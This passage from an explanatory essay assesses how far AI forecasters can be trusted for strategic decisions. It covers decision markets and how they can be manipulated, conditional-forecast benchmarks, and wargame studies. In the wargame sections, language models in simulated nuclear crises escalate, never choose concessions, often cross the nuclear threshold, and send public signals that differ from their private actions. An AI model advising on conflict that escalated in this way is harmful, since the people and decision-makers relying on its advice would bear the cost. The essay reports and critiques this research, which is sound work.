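| Chance of winning otherwise | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of a crisis, given the nomination | 96% | 10% |
| Chance of winning, given the nomination | 90% | 50% |

Both figures in the last row are correct, but a party that used them to pick its candidate would pick the weaker one. To find the effect of the nomination itself, the party has to use the same chance of a crisis for both candidates. With a 20% chance of a crisis, Newsom wins 55% of the time and Ocasio-Cortez about 50%.

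Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no variables like the crisis produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, which would be absurd for a person but only somewhat expensive for a machine. The method works only if the list includes whatever connects the choice to the outcome. A forecaster who left out the economy would still recommend Ocasio-Cortez. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he doesn't know of any studies of how well it works.

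Ordinary conditional forecasts are still useful when the condition is outside the user's control. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* uses the example of when the US would lift a restriction on an AI model. The answer depended heavily on whether the restriction came from an honest mistake or a real risk of foreign access, so separate forecasts for the two causes were more informative than one date. For choices the user controls, FutureSearch offers a different tool, in which it prompts the model to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast each option separately, including how others will react. The company describes this approach as "not grounded in theory but in practice", reasoning that people make causal forecasts in conversation without drawing causal diagrams.

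### Markets that choose between options

Economists have studied how to get honest conditional forecasts from people who bet. In a decision market, traders bet on the outcome of each option, and the organiser uses the prices to choose. Governing this way is called *futarchy*. As *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains, if the prices don't favour a policy, its market shuts down, because nobody will ever see what the policy would have done.

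In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that this refund distorts the prices. For example, an organiser might run markets on two coins and flip only the one with the higher price, with each contract paying $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may pay more for B because other traders might find out which way it always lands. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, so it won't be flipped and the trader will get a refund.

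One reader objected that this works only while B seems unlikely to win. Once B's price is high enough for the organiser to flip it, traders who doubt the coin can profit by selling. The market might still choose the best option, even if its prices for the losing options are unreliable. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of decision markets, answered that prices will settle on whichever conditional estimate wins the most bets, and that a decision-maker should use that estimate. He didn't argue that this estimate would always be the causal one.

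Traders can also gain by steering the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no interest in the outcome can profit by getting a worse option chosen. For example, suppose option A has a 55% chance of success and the market prices it correctly. Option B has a 50% chance, but the market puts it at 30%. The organiser pays traders for reducing the market's squared error on the chosen option:

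- If the trader corrects B to 50%, the organiser chooses A, and the trader earns nothing.
- If the trader pushes B to 56%, the organiser chooses B, and the trader's expected reward is (0.30 − 0.50)² − (0.56 − 0.50)² = 0.036.

The known remedy is to choose partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a design in which every option has some chance of being chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the idea to deciding which scientific studies to repeat. If a study has a 5% chance of selection, the organisers multiply the payoffs in its market by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, traders can expect the same reward as if the study were certain to be repeated, so they have an incentive to forecast honestly on every study.

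The drawback is that the organiser must sometimes take an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Choosing B instead of A 5% of the time lowers the overall chance of success by only a quarter of a percentage point. A retailer setting prices in hundreds of shops can accept that, but no government would start a war at random to improve its forecasts.

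Astral Codex Ten suggests asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly, because it doesn't stand to win money from the person who consults it. This avoids the incentive to manipulate the decision, but developers who use resolved questions to improve the system still get no feedback on the options that people rejected.

### Tests of conditional and causal forecasts

Alexander's essay of November 2026 lists conditional forecasts, causal forecasts and forecasts of AI progress as areas where AI forecasters are still unproven. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but they wouldn't guess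 whether it was better than an average smart person. A new benchmark should make this clearer within a few months.

According to Alexander, both human and AI superforecasters have been too cautious about AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A strategist whose plans depend on AI would therefore have had bad advice from the best human and AI forecasters.

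In simulated worlds, researchers can test forecasts of an action's effects directly by replaying the same moment with and without the action. In the epidemic simulation by Lee and colleagues, models forecast infections after a vaccination campaign that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and their average error was about a quarter of the baseline's. More capable models generally did better. However, the simulated people didn't change their behaviour, so the results don't show how well models forecast an action's effects when people react to it.

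In the strategy game FreeCiv, where rivals react, none of the 24 models beat a baseline that ignored the new fact the models were given. Their forecasts were typically off from the true conditional probability by about 34 percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error, 0.119), though most of this error was already in the forecasts they made before being given the fact.

An earlier pilot by Lee and colleagues changed the game by switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. Knowing about the change made the nine models slightly more accurate. But Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in the republic test, with a Brier score of 0.36 compared with 0.17 in the unchanged game. Rewording the ordinary questions as conditional ones without changing the game hardly affected its score, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues consider these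 tests demonstrations rather than a full benchmark.

Causal forecasts can also be scored against real experiments, because random assignment separates an action's effect from the reasons for taking it. GPT-6 Astra did well on Vivalt's economics experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that giving models records of past experiments improved their predictions of the gains from untried changes to AI systems in all five settings tested, raising rank correlation by an average of 0.27. Models with these records also beat two standard statistical methods. Models can therefore forecast the effects of some actions quite well, but it is unclear how much of that ability remains when an opponent chooses a response.

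### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Wargames let models choose actions against an opponent. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models from the GPT-4 era in such games. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

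In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and also had them forecast. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both players moved at the same time. Payne placed each action on a scale with all-out nuclear war at 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

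| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the opponent, games without a deadline | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

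The models' forecasts were often close while an opponent kept to its habits, but some of the worst misses came when a deadline changed those habits. GPT-5.2 had been restrained in games without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threats as a sign of weak resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won. A leader most needs a warning when an opponent is about to do something new, so a low average error offers little reassurance.

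Another of Payne's examples is weaker evidence against Gemini's forecasting than it looks, because Gemini was nearly right about what GPT-5.2 intended. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 then chose only a final nuclear warning. The game's random accident rule turned that warning into an all-out nuclear war.

The games also show less about the models' own tendencies than the high rates of nuclear use suggest. Payne told the models what kind of leaders they were playing, including one with a reputation for unpredictability, and particular scenarios included deadlines. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar crisis in which the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, even after one got new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when one side was told to settle the dispute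 on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell whether the goals, the free choice of moves or something else explains the difference from Payne's results.

A newer benchmark, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), tests models as advisers instead of players. The project, done with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the same crises, some models recommended a nuclear option about 8% of the time and others 23%. Averaged over the models, the rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

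When Scale AI asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave five identical answers for only 43% of questions. Even an adviser that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would repeat it five times in a row only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But a leader who asks once could still get the minority answer. The scenarios have no correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures which model gives the best advice. Scale AI also warns that the differences between countries could reflect either bias or real differences in their situations.

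None of these studies measures whether a leader would decide better with a model's help. The opponents are usually other models, and comparisons with people are rare, as *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes. In one comparison that Payne cites, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and couldn't meaningfully distinguish between kinds of opponents. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model could capture how weird people are, even if it copied human decisions.

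Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, adds that in an open-ended wargame a model may both propose an action and determine its outcome. A plan can then succeed just because the model judging it rates it as plausible. Matlin would use such games only to look for failures in AI advisers, and argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can check.

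### When both sides consult similar models

Suppose the rival in the pricing example has the same profits and asks a similar model the same question. Each company is told that the other will hold its price with 80% probability, so each cuts. Both forecasts fail, and both companies earn $7 million instead of $10 million. If each had asked whether the other would hold its price after a cut, both would have been told 30% and kept their prices. The harm here comes from asking the wrong question, and it gets worse when many companies use models this way.

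There is some evidence that different systems give similar answers. Astral Codex Ten asked two companies' AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and got 7% from FutureSearch and 8.8% from Preseen. For a US-China treaty to slow down AI, they gave 1% and 2.2%. Good forecasters should agree, so this isn't necessarily a problem. A human superforecaster put the chance for colds at 5–10%.

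Shared mistakes are a problem, because they make a second opinion less valuable. In the city simulation by Lee and colleagues, every one of the 24 models overestimated rare events. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Checking one model against another would have confirmed the error. More generally, suppose two advisers are each wrong 20% of the time:

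- Independent mistakes: both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time
- Mistakes with a correlation of 0.75: both are wrong 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time

The squared errors of pairs of Claude models had about that correlation on Polymarket questions. Models from different companies may be more independent, though the city simulation results suggest they share at least some biases.

A rival could also exploit an adviser whose recommendations it can predict. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents learned to predict GPT-5.2's restraint and escalated because they could rely on it. Results also varied when the same model played both sides. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and finished in 7 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 crossed it on turn 6 and played for 40 turns. These are single games between machines, so they only hint at what might happen if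 two governments relied on the same adviser.

### Are human advisers any better?

One argument for relying on AI forecasters is that they compare well with the alternatives. The best ones now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, while Tetlock found that the experts whom leaders traditionally consult could barely beat chance. AI forecasters are also faster and cheaper. The forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, while Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would take several weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A leader can therefore get forecasts for dozens of options that would previously have had none. Human advisers rarely have a track record on conditional questions either, because forecasts about rejected options can't be checked.

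The opposing argument is that tournaments test a different task. Forecasters can do well on most tournament questions by knowing the historical record and expecting little change, but a strategic choice is often an attempt to cause change. Tiwari and colleagues make the related point that their own results show better probabilities but not better decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding on conditional questions is the most direct evidence for this view, though the models it tested are now about a year old.

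Current results justify consulting an AI forecaster at least as readily as a human expert on the background to a decision, such as whether a rival's government will survive the year. They don't justify assuming that the AI is equally good at predicting how the rival will respond to the decision. There is no reason to prefer an untested human judgement on that question, since both are uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's question about the treaty shows how easily a forecast can be confused with strategic advice. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment at the forecasts of 1% and 2.2%, because his movement had put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. But the low probability doesn't show that the effort is wasted. A campaign that raised the chance from 1% to 2% could be well worth its cost, while one that left it at 1% would be worthless, and the forecasts don't distinguish between them.

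### Conditions for relying on a forecast

What a decision-maker should check differs along the four-step scale from temperatures to share prices.

| Step | Rely on the forecast if | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No reaction, such as tomorrow's temperature | The decision can't change the event, or its effect is physical and well measured | Whether a weather model or another specialised forecast is better |
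| 2. People act but don't see the forecast, such as monthly births | Experiments or records exist for similar actions | Whether the forecast is for each option, with the same background conditions |
| 3. People respond to each other, such as in a ceasefire | The decision would stay the same if the forecast of the response were badly wrong | What each rival wants, and how it would answer each option |
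| 4. Expectations set the outcome, such as a share price | The forecaster has a specific reason to disagree with a current price | Whether trading or publishing the forecast would move the price |

The condition for step 3 is the hardest to meet. In the pricing example, the forecast was 30% and the break-even point was 43%, so an error of 13 points would reverse the decision. The models' typical error in FreeCiv was more than twice that. Those models ran mostly at their lowest effort, and a real market differs from a game, but the company would still be unwise to treat 30% as exact. It could have relied on the forecast much more safely if the break-even point had been 90%.

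Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and deciding in advance which observable events should prompt a company to reconsider its plan. The company could cut its price in one region and agree beforehand to stop if the rival matches it within a month. It could also choose the region at random and record a forecast for the regions with and without the cut. After a few such trials, the company would know how well its forecaster predicts this rival's response to the company's moves, which it can't learn from any public tournament.
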